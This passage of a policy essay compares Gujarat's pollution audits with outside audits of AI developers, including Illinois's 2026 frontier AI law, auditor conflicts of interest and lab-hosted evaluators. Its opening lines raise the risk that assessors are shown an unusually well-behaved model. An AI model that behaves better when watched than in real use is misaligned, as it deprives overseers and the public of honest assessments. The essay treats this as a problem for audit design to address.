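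Developers could also present assessors with an unusually well-behaved model. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so plants could run their pollution controls for the visit. Unannounced tests of the version that customers use would make this harder.

Finally, more honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. An honest assessment of an AI model gives its developer less reason to change anything if nobody will penalize a bad result.

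### Who pays the assessors now

Illinois has adopted the first law in the United States that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits begin in 2028. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. The developer must also publish the report,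 with redactions.

These rules resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. They prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the audit provisions don't prevent it from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average, even though this year's fee is fixed. The text doesn't provide for random assignment, a central fund or re-checks, and it doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve the same developer. It is also unclear how much re-checks would help. Auditors must assess whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, which an industry representative quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful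 AI models advances* objected would require highly subjective decisions.

Evaluators whom an AI laboratory hosts voluntarily could face stronger pressure. If the laboratory selects them, pays them and controls their access to its models, it can legally end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Outside funding would remove only part of that pressure, because evaluators can't do the work without access. A laboratory could make the arrangement more credible by letting someone else choose the evaluators and guaranteeing their access for a fixed period, whatever they report.
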